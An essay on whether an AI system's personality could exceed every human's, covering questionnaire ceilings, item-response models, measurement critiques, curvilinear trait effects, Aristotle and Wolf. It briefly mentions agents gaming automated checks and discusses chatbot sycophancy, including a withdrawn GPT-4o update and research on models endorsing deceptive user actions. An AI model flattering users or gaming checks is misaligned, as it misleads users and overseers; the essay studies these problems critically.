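Personality questionnaires have a low ceiling. Suppose conscientiousness scores average 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The top score of 5 is then (5 − 3.5) / 0.7, or 2.1 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, 1.6% of people are at or beyond that point, which is about 130 million of the 8.2 billion people alive. A system that gave the most conscientious answer to every question would tie with all of them.

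Published figures are similar. In 2017 Soto and John introduced the BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire with 12 items per trait, and reported conscientiousness scores for two groups.

| Reference group | Mean | Standard deviation | Top score, in standard deviations above the mean | People at or beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustrative example | 3.50 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 130 million |
| 1,000 website visitors | 3.43 | 0.77 | 2.0 | 170 million |
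| 459 students | 3.44 | 0.64 | 2.4 | 60 million |

The estimate drops by almost two-thirds when students replace website visitors as the reference group. Neither group represents humanity. For example, 82% of the website visitors lived in the United States and 65% were under 30.

If conscientiousness among 8.2 billion people followed a normal curve, the most conscientious person would be expected to score about 6.4 standard deviations above average. In the illustrative example, where the average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7, that is a score of 3.5 + 6.4 × 0.7, or about 8. The scale ends at 5, about a third of the way from the average to that score.

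The figure of 8 is unreliable because nobody has checked that the normal curve holds that far out. Even on a scale without a ceiling, the highest scorer among 1,000 people would typically be only about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Extreme cases also tend to have unusual causes. Men's heights, which average roughly 175 cm with a standard deviation of about 7 cm, fit a normal curve well when they result from many small influences. But Robert Wadlow, whose pituitary gland produced too much growth hormone, reached 272 cm, about 14 standard deviations above average, which is practically impossible under that curve. The most conscientious person alive could likewise be far beyond 8, or well short of it if human conscientiousness has a natural limit.

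Psychologists could raise the ceiling by adding more demanding statements, such as "I have never missed a deadline". They have had little reason to, because they design questionnaires to tell ordinary people apart. Sühr and colleagues stress that test developers select and calibrate items for a defined population, such as English-speaking adults. Soto and John found that the BFI-2 measures conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness less precisely at very high levels than at very low ones.

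### Two models of how people answer

Whether more demanding statements would help depends on how respondents decide to agree. In a dominance model, more of the trait always makes agreement more likely. The simplest is the formula that Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(agree) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here θ is the respondent's trait level and b is the statement's difficulty, the trait level at which someone has a 50% chance of agreeing. In this example, θ is measured in standard deviations from the human average. The probability of agreeing, plotted against θ, forms an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, rises most steeply at b and levels off just below 1.

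If a statement's difficulty, b, is 1, an average person (θ = 0) agrees with it 27% of the time and a very conscientious one (θ = 3) agrees 88% of the time. A system at θ = 6 agrees 99.3% of the time and one at θ = 10 agrees 99.99% of the time, so their answers look almost the same. Telling them apart requires statements with a difficulty of about 8. But only about one average person in 3,000 would agree with such a statement, and people who misread it could easily outnumber those who meant it. Researchers therefore couldn't estimate its difficulty well from human answers.

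Chess ratings avoid this problem. They use much the same formula, with an opponent in place of the statement, and programs extend the scale by playing one another. Researchers could try something similar with many AI systems that differ in trait level, using systems just above the human range to calibrate statements for systems further above it.

That would not work if people answer in the way an ideal-point model describes. In these models, agreement is most likely when a statement matches the respondent's own level, and it falls on both sides. Take the statement "I check important emails three times before sending them". Careless people disagree because they never check, but someone who checks every email 20 times might disagree too. A simple version of the model is

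P(agree) = e^(−(θ − b)² / 4)

where b is now the trait level that the statement describes. The curve is a hill with its peak at b. The table compares a dominance item of difficulty 1.5 with an ideal-point item located at 3.

| Trait level (0 = human average) | Agreement, dominance model | Agreement, ideal-point model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18% | 11% |
| 1 | 38% | 37% |
| 2 | 62% | 78% |
| 3 | 82% | 100% |
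| 6 | 99% | 11% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

The values in both columns increase as the trait level rises to 3, and on a normal curve only about one person in 740 is above that level. Researchers with only human answers would therefore have little warning that the two models make opposite predictions for a system at 6 or 10.

Under the ideal-point model, an extremely conscientious system would disagree with "I am messy", but also with moderately conscientious statements, because they understate how conscientious it is. If it strongly disagreed with every item and half of them were reversed, ordinary scoring would give it 3.0, the same as any constant answer and below the human average. An extremely careless system would give identical answers, because every item would describe someone more conscientious than it is.

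There is reasonable evidence for the ideal-point account in people. Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark argue in *75 years After Likert* (2010) that it suits personality questions better than the dominance account. In *Item Responding in Personality Assessment*, Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues compared two models of each kind on answers to the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire and found that ideal-point models could fit the answers as well as dominance models or better. One reason is that ideal-point models can also fit items on which agreement only rises, as it does up to level 3 in the table. In *Constructing Personality scales under the Assumptions of an Ideal Point*, Chernyshenko, Stark and colleagues studied orderliness, a part of conscientiousness, and found that ideal-point methods allowed more flexible scales without making the scores less valid.

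But a good fit among people doesn't show how an extreme system would answer. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, in *Issues not to be overlooked in the dominance versus ideal point controversy*, accept that people answer such questions by making a comparison, and ask what they compare themselves to. A system might strongly agree that it is careful if it compared itself with people, but might not if it compared itself with a calculator.

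### Whether a trait is a quantity or only an ordering

Both models treat distances along a trait as meaningful, so a system at 6 is twice as far above average as a person at 3. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) objects that psychologists assume this without testing it.

Michell distinguishes order from quantity. The levels of an attribute are ordered when exactly one of any two different levels is greater, and when a > b and b > c always imply a > c. The levels of a quantity must also add together. When one stick is longer than another, a third length makes up the difference, which is why "twice as long" makes sense. Psychologists can see that Ben is more conscientious than Ana, but according to Michell, their theories don't explain what it would mean for Ben to have twice as much of the trait, or for the gap between him and Ana to equal the gap between two other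 people.

Michell thinks the distances that the Rasch formula seems to supply come from error. Someone who agrees with a statement 88% of the time is 2 units above its difficulty, and someone who agrees 98% of the time is about 4 units above. If psychologists could remove every distraction and misreading, both people would always agree with the statement, and only the order of people and statements would remain. Better observation would therefore eliminate the distances, even though it makes measurements more precise in other sciences.

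An engineer could make a language model look "superhuman" on this scale without changing the network, by reducing the randomness in its answers. Suppose a model agrees with a statement of difficulty 0 about 88% of the time, which puts it at θ = 2. Halving the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, squares the odds of agreement from about 7 to 1 to about 55 to 1. The model then agrees 98% of the time, which puts it at θ = 4. With no randomness it always agrees, and the formula gives no finite value for θ.

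In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004), Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply to an earlier version of Michell's argument. They accept that the argument applies to older test theory but consider it largely irrelevant to models like Rasch's, which researchers can check against data. Michell answers that a good fit is weak evidence, because test developers usually discard badly fitting items until the model fits.

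Michell later went further and argued that the steps on many psychological scales differ in kind. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) starts from a remark by Binet, who built the first intelligence scale but said that it classified people and did not measure intelligence. To explain the remark, Michell traces the idea of orderings with unlike steps through other thinkers, from Euclid to the philosopher Henri Bergson. Michell also discusses a scale of how independently elderly people can live. Losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe both reduce independence, but Michell sees no common substance in which to compare them.

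In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, the philosopher Larroulet Philippi thinks this argument fails to rule out measurement, because psychologists can treat a trait as a hidden cause of many different acts instead of as the collection of acts. His main precedent is the measurement of earthquakes, which scientists once graded by effects such as panic and fallen plaster. In 1935 Charles Richter proposed a quantity underlying the movements that seismometers record, and corrected for their distance from the earthquake. His proposal would have failed if instruments in different places had assigned different magnitudes to the same earthquake. *Causal Rasch models* (2013) defends psychological measurement in a similar way, by comparing tests of reading ability to thermometers.

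This is a good defense of the possibility of measuring traits, but no one has yet done for conscientiousness what Richter did for earthquakes. Psychologists would need a theory of, for example, how much an extra hour of dull work increases lapses. They would then have to show that the same person comes out at the same level on different kinds of work. Larroulet Philippi accepts that the burden of proof is on those who believe traits are quantities, and that serious attempts are rare.

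If Michell is right, saying that a system is eight standard deviations above the average person has no meaning, because the distance depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The claim that the system is more conscientious than every human could still be true, and percentiles would still be meaningful, because both require only a ranking.

Average scores are harder to justify. Suppose a system scores 5 for tidiness and 3 for keeping promises, and Ben scores 4 for both. Both average 4, but that makes them equally conscientious only if the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. If the steps can't be compared, neither is more conscientious than the other. Larroulet Philippi raises this as a problem for Michell's own account, which can't always rank people who lose their abilities in different orders. *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* (2022) treats even the ordering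 of a psychological attribute as something researchers have to test.

A safer claim is that a system matches or beats every person on each part of conscientiousness, and beats each of them on at least one part. Testing this requires only ranking the scores on each part, without measuring the gaps between them or deciding how much tidiness counts relative to keeping promises. The standard is also much harder to meet than a high average score.

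### Counting conduct

Another option is to count what people and systems do. Forty broken promises are twice as many as twenty, whether or not conscientiousness is a quantity. Counts also don't require a reference population, although someone still has to measure how well people do to tell whether a system does better. The BFI-2 divides conscientiousness into three facets, each of which suggests something to count.

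| Facet | What a tester could count | How the count could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organization | Files that a colleague can find without asking | Software may file everything by a fixed rule |
| Productiveness | Tasks finished on time without a reminder | A faster system has more time to spare |
| Responsibility | Promises kept, own errors corrected | A system may promise only what is easy |

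The share of promises kept cannot exceed 100%, but the rate of broken promises can still distinguish people and systems near that limit. If the most reliable person breaks 1 promise in 1,000 and a system breaks 1 in 10,000, both keep nearly all their promises, but the system breaks them a tenth as often.

Showing such a difference takes long records. Somebody who kept all of 20 promises could still have a failure rate of 14%, because a person with that rate would keep 20 in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). For a system that kept all of 10,000 promises, the same reasoning gives a maximum failure rate of about 0.03%. A person who made five promises a day would need five and a half years to match that record. Nobody keeps such records for the most reliable people alive, so showing that a system beats everyone in a study would be easier than showing that it beats every living person.

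Errors left unchecked are easier to study. A tester could plant 1,000 small mistakes in documents that people and a system have to use for some other purpose, then count how many remain at the end. Suppose the average clerk leaves 300, the most careful of 500 clerks leaves 40 and the system leaves 5. The best clerk's score isn't perfect, so a higher score is possible, and the system achieves one by leaving an eighth as many mistakes.

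This could still be a difference in eyesight or spelling. To separate carefulness from ability, the tester could later ask participants to look for the mistakes, and count only the ones they found when asked but had left alone before. That would measure the gap between what participants usually do and the best they can do, which is close to what people mean by carelessness.

Michell's objection also applies to counts if they are meant to measure the trait. Forgetting to water a plant and forgetting to collect a child from school each count as one broken promise, though the second is more serious. Leaving half as many errors doesn't necessarily mean being twice as conscientious. A count can support the claim that an AI leaves fewer errors than anyone tested, but that claim is about conduct, and applying it to the trait requires a further argument.

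### Reliability without temptation

Because software may have no competing wishes, such as to go home early, its excellent record may show only that it had nothing to resist. The Rasch formula helps here if the strength of a temptation, t, replaces the difficulty of a statement:

P(keeps promise) = e^(θ − t) / (1 + e^(θ − t))

A person with θ = 3 who faces a temptation of strength 0 keeps a promise 95% of the time. So does a machine with θ = 0 facing a temptation of strength −3. The rate depends only on the difference between θ and the temptation's strength, t, so no number of kept promises can show which of the two has more of the trait unless the tester varies the temptation.

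Requiring only machines to resist strong temptations would be unfair. Someone who loves tidying gets full marks for "I get chores done right away", and the questionnaire does not measure how hard the chores were for her. On Buss and Craik's view, a trait summarizes what somebody does, so reliably doing the right thing should be enough for both her and a machine. But people who call her conscientious usually also expect her to do work she dislikes, such as filing her tax return. A record of easy successes gives little support for that prediction, whether it is about a person or a machine.

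AI systems may also have something like temptation and tiredness. Models tend to follow instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer, and an agent rewarded for passing automated checks may take a shortcut that passes them without doing the work. A tester could gradually make the honest route longer and the shortcut easier to hide, and add more irrelevant text to the conversation, recording the system's failures at each step. People could do the same work under conditions that tempt or tire them, such as having a phone on the desk or working a tenth hour without a break.

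If the system's failures hardly increased while even the steadiest people's rose sharply, it would be fair to call it more dependable than anyone tested under those conditions. It would be fair to call it more conscientious only if its shortcuts were as tempting to it as the phone was to the people, and bribes in a test of honesty raise the same problem.

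## Whether more of a trait is better

A chess program with a higher rating beats more opponents, and more skill never makes it lose. Personality traits may not work this way. A system more conscientious than anyone alive could be a worse colleague than a moderately careful person, because it might spend a week checking a memo that nobody will read.

### Traits and job performance

In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2011), Grant and Schwartz reviewed the evidence that positive traits can become harmful at high levels. They argue that psychologists had concentrated on the benefits of these traits and overlooked how often this happens. A graph of the benefit against the level of the trait would look like an upside-down U. *The Too Much of a Good Thing Effect in Management* (Pierce and Aguinis, 2013) makes the broader claim that all seemingly positive relations eventually level off, at a point that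 depends on the context, and often turn negative. This is hard to refute, because when a study finds a straight line, a defender can always say that the relation would level off beyond the range studied.

Le, Oh and colleagues (2011), in a paper that is also called *Too Much of a Good Thing*, tested the idea on 602 employees of a large public organization in the American Midwest. The employees rated their own conscientiousness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism), and supervisors rated their work. The researchers then fitted the formula

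performance = a + b × trait + c × trait²

where the trait is in standard deviations from the average. If c is negative, the line bends downwards and peaks where the trait equals −b / 2c. For simple jobs, such as typist or driver, b was 0.23 and c was −0.51, so performance peaked at a conscientiousness of 0.23 / 1.02, or about 0.2. For complex jobs, such as accountant or engineer, it peaked at 2.3.

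The table shows the ratings that these formulas predict. The lowest possible rating is 6 and the highest is 36.

| Conscientiousness (0 = average) | Simple jobs | Complex jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| 1 | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| 2 | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 26.4 |
| 8 | −5.6 | 19.1 |

The last row is for a hypothetical AI system far above the human range. In simple jobs its predicted rating is −5.6, which is impossible. The formula summarizes data on people who are mostly within two standard deviations of the average, and it can't predict ratings far outside that range. Even the drop at 3 is partly guesswork, since so few people are that conscientious.

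The curve was also slight. A straight line for conscientiousness explained 2.8% of the differences in task performance, and allowing the line to curve explained another 1.4%. When Le and colleagues repeated the study with 956 employees of 25 organizations, they found no curve for conscientiousness.

Other results are also mixed. In *Uncovering Curvilinear Relationships Between Conscientiousness and Job Performance* (2014), Carter, Dalal and colleagues counted 34 earlier tests, 15 of which had found a curved relationship. They suspected that ordinary scoring was hiding the curve, so they rescored two sets of questionnaires with an ideal-point model, which allows for people disagreeing with a statement because they have more of the trait than it describes. All eight of their tests then showed a curve, compared with three of eight under ordinary scoring, but the curve explained only 0.6% to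 2.1% of the differences in performance.

If a trait is only an ordering, as Michell argues, researchers could stretch or compress its scale. That would change the shape of a curve but could not remove a real peak, because everyone would stay in the same order. Ideal-point scoring does change the order. It moves some people with top marks on the questionnaire down to the middle, which can create a new peak. Carter and colleagues think the new order is the correct one. In support, they report that simulated hiring with ideal-point scores would have selected fewer people who later left because of poor performance or bad behavior. However, each simulation selected only 100 people, so some of these differences may reflect only a few employees.

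Larger studies have found little or no curvature. *A large sample investigation of the presence of nonlinear personality-job performance relationships* (2018) covers 123 data sets, all from one Big Five questionnaire. It reports minimal curvature, very small average declines in performance at high trait levels, and no effect of job complexity. Nickel, Roberts and Chernyshenko (2019) state their result in their title, *No Evidence of a Curvilinear Relation Between Conscientiousness and Relationship, Work, and Health Outcomes*. Hostility to ideal-point methods is an unlikely explanation, since Chernyshenko helped develop them for personality scales.

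The straight-line relations are weak too. *Big five personality traits and performance*, which combines more than 50 meta-analyses, reports a correlation with performance of 0.19 for conscientiousness and 0.10 for agreeableness. Conscientiousness therefore explains under 4% of the differences in performance between people.

The benefits of extraversion may level off without extraversion becoming harmful. In *Curvilinear Effects of Extraversion on Socialization Outcomes Among Chinese College Students*, Deng, Chen and Yao (2021) studied 371 first-year students at a Chinese university. More extraverted students were better accepted and less depressed up to a point, beyond which more extraversion made no difference. *Personality characteristics that are valued in teams* also reports diminishing returns to extraversion in two samples, but a curved relation between agreeableness and teamwork in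 only one of them.

Within the human range, being more conscientious usually helps a little and seldom does much harm. This is weak evidence about an AI system that is more conscientious than any human. The effect may also depend on the job.

### Extremes as disorders

Clinical psychologists offer a different reason to doubt that extreme traits are desirable. Thomas Widiger and others regard personality disorders as extreme or maladaptive versions of ordinary traits. On this view, obsessive-compulsive personality disorder lies at the high end of conscientiousness. People with this disorder may be so perfectionistic that they can't finish their work, or so attached to rules that they lose sight of what the work is for. Dependent personality disorder combines high agreeableness with high neuroticism, and people who have it may find it hard to disagree with others for fear of losing their support.

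Some evidence for this view comes from outside clinics. *The Downsides of Extreme Conscientiousness for Psychological Well-being* reports a curved relation between conscientiousness and well-being in 912 people. The parts of conscientiousness most closely linked to obsessive-compulsive tendencies contributed most to lower well-being.

Ordinary questionnaire scores for conscientiousness have often correlated only weakly with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder. In 2001, Haigler and Widiger reworded the questions to describe too much of a trait, for example by adding "excessively", and the correlations with personality disorders became much stronger. People who see these disorders as extremes of ordinary traits can say that the usual questions stop short of the extreme and the new ones reached it. A skeptic can answer that "excessively careful" expresses a judgment as well as an amount,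 so people who agree with it are already admitting to a problem, and a stronger correlation with a disorder is to be expected.

Clinicians also diagnose a disorder only when an extreme trait causes distress or makes it difficult to live and work. A surgeon and a novelist could be equally meticulous, but if the novelist has spent nine years rewriting one chapter, only the novelist might need help. The equivalent question for an AI system is how its behavior affects its work and the people who rely on it.

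The two extremes of a trait need not be equally bad. Clinicians treat many people for severe anxiety but rarely see anyone who complains of being too calm. Too little fear can still be dangerous, for example to a climber who never checks the rope.

In 2020, Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues asked experts to describe a psychologically healthy person on the 30 facets of Costa and McCrae's questionnaire. The experts largely agreed with one another. They described someone open to feelings, straightforward, rich in positive emotions and low on the facets of neuroticism, but they did not put every facet at the end of its scale. In samples totaling more than 3,000 people, those whose own profiles were closer to this one tended to have higher self-esteem and better self-control and to be less aggressive.

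If the ideal is a target profile, a system would outdo everyone by matching it more closely than any person does. If the target for assertiveness is 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, someone who scores 3.7 is closer to it than a system that scores 5. A system that matched the whole profile exactly could not improve any further. The profile is also only as good as the experts' opinion of health, and the experts were thinking of people. Positive emotions are a sign of health in somebody who can feel miserable, but it is unclear why they would make a booking system healthier.

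### Flattery by chatbots

A pleasant trait can become harmful in a chatbot. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released an update on April 25, 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that led it to endorse harmful statements. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had been trying to improve the model's "default personality" and describes the result as "overly flattering or agreeable".

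The cause was partly a poor measure of success. OpenAI explains in the same statement that it trains models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this time it had relied too much on short-term feedback. People tend to like praise when they get it, even if it later leads them into a bad decision. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users adjust the model's manner. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company also concluded it should test for personality problems as it tests for safety risks.

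The habit extended beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more often, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. For instance, if people approved of 40 out of 100 actions, a model with this tendency would approve of 60.

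The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models to please users therefore has an incentive to make them more sycophantic, even if it doesn't intend to.

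The 50% figure compares averages, so some people may still be more sycophantic than any of these models. The models date from 2025, so the gap may differ in newer ones.

### Too agreeable, or something else

Sycophancy can naturally be described as agreeableness beyond the normal human level. Giving way to others is part of the trait, and Fitz and colleagues' models gave in less often when described as disagreeable. On this account, post-training increased agreeableness, and the April update increased it too much.

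Sycophancy matches some parts of agreeableness but not others. Costa and McCrae's facets of agreeableness include both compliance and straightforwardness, and a flatterer is compliant but not straightforward. In HEXACO, the six-factor model, flattering people for advantage lowers a person's score on honesty-humility, a separate factor from agreeableness. OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. A system could therefore be extremely compliant and rather dishonest, and a single agreeableness score would average the two.

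Whether more of a trait is better also depends on who benefits. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he read his sister's diary to win an argument, and it answers that he was right to stand up for himself. The reply is kind to him but not to his sister. Unusually considerate people tend to think of those who aren't present, so it would be odd to call a chatbot that approves of manipulation more considerate than any human.

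A tester could distinguish agreeableness from sycophancy by having both sides of a quarrel consult the same model in separate conversations. A very agreeable model might urge each side to see the other's point of view, while a sycophantic one would tell both that they were right. The test would be more informative than the model's agreeableness score because it would show whether the model is considerate in general or only towards the person it is talking to.

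On present evidence, sycophancy looks mostly like a different failing from excessive agreeableness, though excessive compliance is part of it. In Han and colleagues' experiments, telling models to be agreeable did not reliably make them more sycophantic. The harm also falls differently, since extremely agreeable people bear much of it themselves, whereas a chatbot that agrees too readily harms its user. According to *In the extreme, some good personality traits can turn bad*, an opinion piece in Khaleej Times, extremely agreeable people tend to earn less than moderately agreeable ones and may be less likely to voice creative ideas.

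### Aristotle on the mean and on superhuman virtue

Making chatbots moderately agreeable would not solve the problem, because a moderate amount can also be wrong. The psychologists often cite Aristotle for the value of moderation, and in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes each virtue of character as a mean between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. But he denies that the mean is a fixed midpoint. If ten pounds of food is too much and two pounds too little, a trainer should not prescribe six pounds for everyone, since that would be too little for the champion wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Similarly, a good-tempered person gets angry with the right people, for the right reasons and for the right length of time, so someone who reacts to a massacre with the same mild irritation as to a late bus is not good-tempered, even though the irritation is moderate.

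*Lost in Translation* disputes research suggesting that people can have too much of a good thing. It argues that if virtue means doing what suits each situation, nobody can have too much of it. On this view, psychologists find an excess because they measure general tendencies, such as how agreeable someone is on average, and call those virtues.

An average leaves out information. Suppose sensible advisers have decided how far a chatbot should go along with a user in each of three cases, on a scale from 0 (object firmly) to 10 (agree completely).

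| Case | Suitable level | Flatterer | Moderate system | Good judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of a birthday invitation | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Quarrel in which both sides are at fault | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan to stop taking heart medicine | 1 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Average level | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Average distance from the suitable level | – | 4.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The moderate system and the good judge have the same average, so a test of general agreeableness would give them the same score, even though the good judge's errors are about a quarter as large as the moderate system's.

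Aristotle also wrote about character beyond the human range. At the start of Book VII he names three conditions to avoid: vice, weakness of will and brutishness. He suggests that the opposite of brutishness is "superhuman virtue", a heroic or divine kind. He quotes Priam, who says in the *Iliad* that Hector seemed to be the son of a god rather than of a mortal, and mentions a saying that humans become gods through an excess of virtue.

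This is puzzling, because Aristotle argues in Book II that there is no excess of courage or temperance. Courage is the right response to danger, and going beyond it is reckless, so Hector can't be superhumanly courageous by being bolder than everyone else. One reading that fits both passages is that Hector responds rightly in situations where even very good people would fail, such as when he is exhausted, provoked and certain to lose. He would then surpass others in how reliably he responds rightly, and his boldness would vary with the danger.

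Aristotle adds that a god has no virtue, just as an animal has no vice, because a god's condition is higher than virtue. Later in the book he finds it absurd to imagine gods bravely facing danger or returning deposits. Similarly, it is hard to credit software with virtue for keeping its promises when nothing tempts it to break them. Aristotle places his gods above virtue because he has other reasons to think them excellent. A hammer also lacks fear, so the absence of fear would not be enough to show that the gods are excellent.

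### Wolf's moral saints

Even if someone could be morally better than everyone else, that might not be an attractive way to be. In "Moral Saints" (1982), the philosopher Susan Wolf imagines a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. One kind of saint is happy only when making others happy. Another has ordinary desires but sacrifices them out of duty. Wolf is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are moral saints.

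Part of Wolf's argument is that someone who devotes every spare hour to relieving hunger can't also read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her tennis. The rest is about character. A saint has to be patient and charitable towards everyone, and so can't enjoy a cynical joke at somebody's expense. Wolf expects such a person to be dull or humorless. She concludes that moral goodness is only one standard for judging a life, and that it is reasonable not to want as much of it as possible.

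Robert Adams replied in "Saints" (1984) that Wolf's saint resembles no actual saint. Francis of Assisi and Gandhi, for example, were not bland. Adams thinks Wolf wrongly assumes that a saint tries to make each action as good as possible. We don't normally think less of someone for taking a nap instead of spending the time on moral self-examination, and a person who treated every half hour as a moral test would seem anxious rather than holy. A saint could also love music for its own sake.

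The reply rebuts the picture of the saint as a bore, but it does not refute Wolf's main claim. If real saints are admirable partly for their charm, courage or love of music, then people judge them by more than their moral goodness, as she said.

Susan Wolf's "Moral Saints" argues that someone who spends all their time feeding the hungry has none left for things like playing the oboe. This argument has less force against software, because a company can run the same model in thousands of conversations at once, so helping one user need not leave it less time for anything else. Wolf's worry that a moral saint would be humorless or bland still applies. A chatbot that is encouraging to everyone about everything can't tease a friend or say that a poem is bad, and users may find it tiresome long before it does any harm.

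### Better judged

Aristotle's account suggests a sense of "superhuman" that avoids most of these problems. A system would have a superhuman character if its responses suited their situations better than any person's did. It might be gentler than most people with a grieving user and blunter than most with someone who plans to drive home drunk, without being extreme on any trait. Its average distance in the table would be smaller than any person's. Because a smaller distance is always better, this claim is again like one about chess.

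Someone has to decide what level of each trait is suitable. The rules of chess determine who has won, but suitable trait levels could be decided in several ways, and these would give different answers.

Users are poor judges of how often a model should approve of what they did if they judge on the spot, since the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering model. OpenAI's plan to consider users' long-term satisfaction is an improvement, but a man who never learns that he wronged his sister may stay satisfied with flattery for life. Cheng and colleagues compared models' responses with ordinary people's, which shows how the two differ but not how often anyone should approve, because people flatter one another too. A developer can write down its own principles, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, but its interests will influence what it writes.

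Aristotle defines the mean as what a person of practical wisdom would choose. This gives some guidance, because people often recognize good judgment in a friend or doctor from how things turn out. The standard is harder to apply to a system that is supposed to judge better than everyone, because whenever it disagreed with the wisest people available, they would count the disagreement as its mistake. The same can happen on emotional intelligence tests.

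A panel of experts can partly get around this. If one expert's ratings of suitable responses have a reliability of 0.30, the average of 20 experts has a reliability of about 0.90. A typical expert's ratings then correlate with the panel's underlying consensus at √0.30, or about 0.55, because each expert overlooks some things and judges less well on some days. If the best member's ratings correlated with the consensus at 0.70 and a system's at 0.80, the system would apply the panel's standard better than any of the people who set it. Researchers could discover this without a panel member who was wiser than the system.

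The panel members could still all make the same mistake. American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. In 1960, a system that told a gay man there was nothing wrong with him would have given better advice than many of them, and a panel would have marked it down. Testers could catch some of these shared mistakes by tracking what happens to people after they take the advice. For example, they could follow 1,000 people who had asked about a failing marriage, half of them advised by the system and half by experienced counselors, and ask them a year later how they were doing. Someone would still have to decide whether a couple who parted on good terms did better or worse than one who stayed together unhappily.

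## Whether whole personalities can be ranked

An AI system could be more patient than any person but less honest than most. Calling its whole personality superhuman would require combining its traits into one comparison. Psychologists do this for mental abilities when they speak of general intelligence, and some think personality has a general factor too.

### Why psychologists speak of general intelligence

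People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality* (Revelle and Wilt, 2010) illustrates this with nine tests from 1941, which covered skills such as vocabulary, forming four-letter words and continuing a series of letters. All 36 correlations between the tests are positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.83 and averaging about 0.48.

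To measure how much the tests have in common, researchers can add up each person's scores and estimate

general saturation = variance of the total due to the general factor / variance of the total

For the nine tests this is 0.74, so about three-quarters of the differences in people's totals reflect something that all nine tests share.

A positive average correlation isn't enough to show that a set of tests shares a common factor. Suppose six tests have an average correlation of 0.3. If all 15 correlations equal 0.3, the general saturation is 0.72. But the tests could also form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group and 0 between them. The average is still 0.3 (6 × 0.75 / 15), but no factor is common to all six tests, so the general saturation is 0.

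A general factor need not correspond to a single thing in the brain. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, warns psychologists against treating such factors as real things, in either ability or personality. But a total score is a useful summary when its parts tend to rise together. Mental tests also have right answers, so it is clear which end of the scale is better.

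### A general factor of personality

In 2007 the Slovenian psychologist Janek Musek proposed that personality also has a general factor, which he called the "Big One". People who score high on it are emotionally stable, agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open. In *The General Factor of Personality*, Musek (2017) describes it as the scientific counterpart of the everyday contrast between a "good" and a "difficult" personality. If this is right, a superhuman personality might simply be one that scores extremely high on the general factor.

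The psychologists J. Philippe Rushton and Dimitri van der Linden also defended the idea. *The General Factor of Personality* (2010), a meta-analysis by van der Linden and colleagues, examined correlations among the Big Five in 144,117 people. Van der Linden and others interpret the general factor as social effectiveness, roughly how well someone gets on with other people and reaches their goals in dealing with them. In support, Musek cites studies in which high scorers were more popular and committed fewer offenses, and *Beyond metacognition* lists links with winning student leadership positions and earning more. *The general factor of personality and job performance* (Pelt, van der Linden and colleagues, 2017) reports that the general factor correlates at 0.34 on average with measures of performance at work, more than any single Big Five trait does. *The Relation of Personality and Intelligence*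 found no substantial correlation between the general factor and reasoning ability, so the factor isn't a measure of intelligence.

The traits correlate with each other much more weakly than mental tests do. In one sample that Musek reports, the ten correlations among the Big Five average 0.23 when neuroticism is reversed to give emotional stability. The highest is 0.44, between agreeableness and emotional stability, and the lowest is 0.01, between agreeableness and openness. Openness has a loading of only 0.16 on the general factor. In *General Factor of Personality and Its Relationship with the Dark Triad*, a study of Slovenian adolescents, openness did not correlate significantly with any of the other four traits.

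Critics think flattering self-descriptions produce much of this pattern. Suppose the five traits are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, but people also shift all their answers towards the flattering end by different amounts. If these shifts have a variance of 0.3, every pair of trait scores will correlate at 0.3 / (1 + 0.3), or 0.23. Self-flattery that varies about half as much as each trait, measured in standard deviations, would therefore be enough to produce the average correlation in Musek's sample.

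There is good evidence that something like this happens. Replication Index's *When personality psychologists are high* (2019) describes a 2006 study by DeYoung that separated people's traits from the effects of the measurement method and found that a general tendency to give favorable ratings contributes to the correlations among the Big Five. Other researchers have tried to make the questions less flattering. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, for example, "Like order" becomes "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order". The paper reports that such changes reduced socially desirable answering and made the traits easier to tell apart. But the new wording also describes a fussier person, so it may measure a somewhat different trait.

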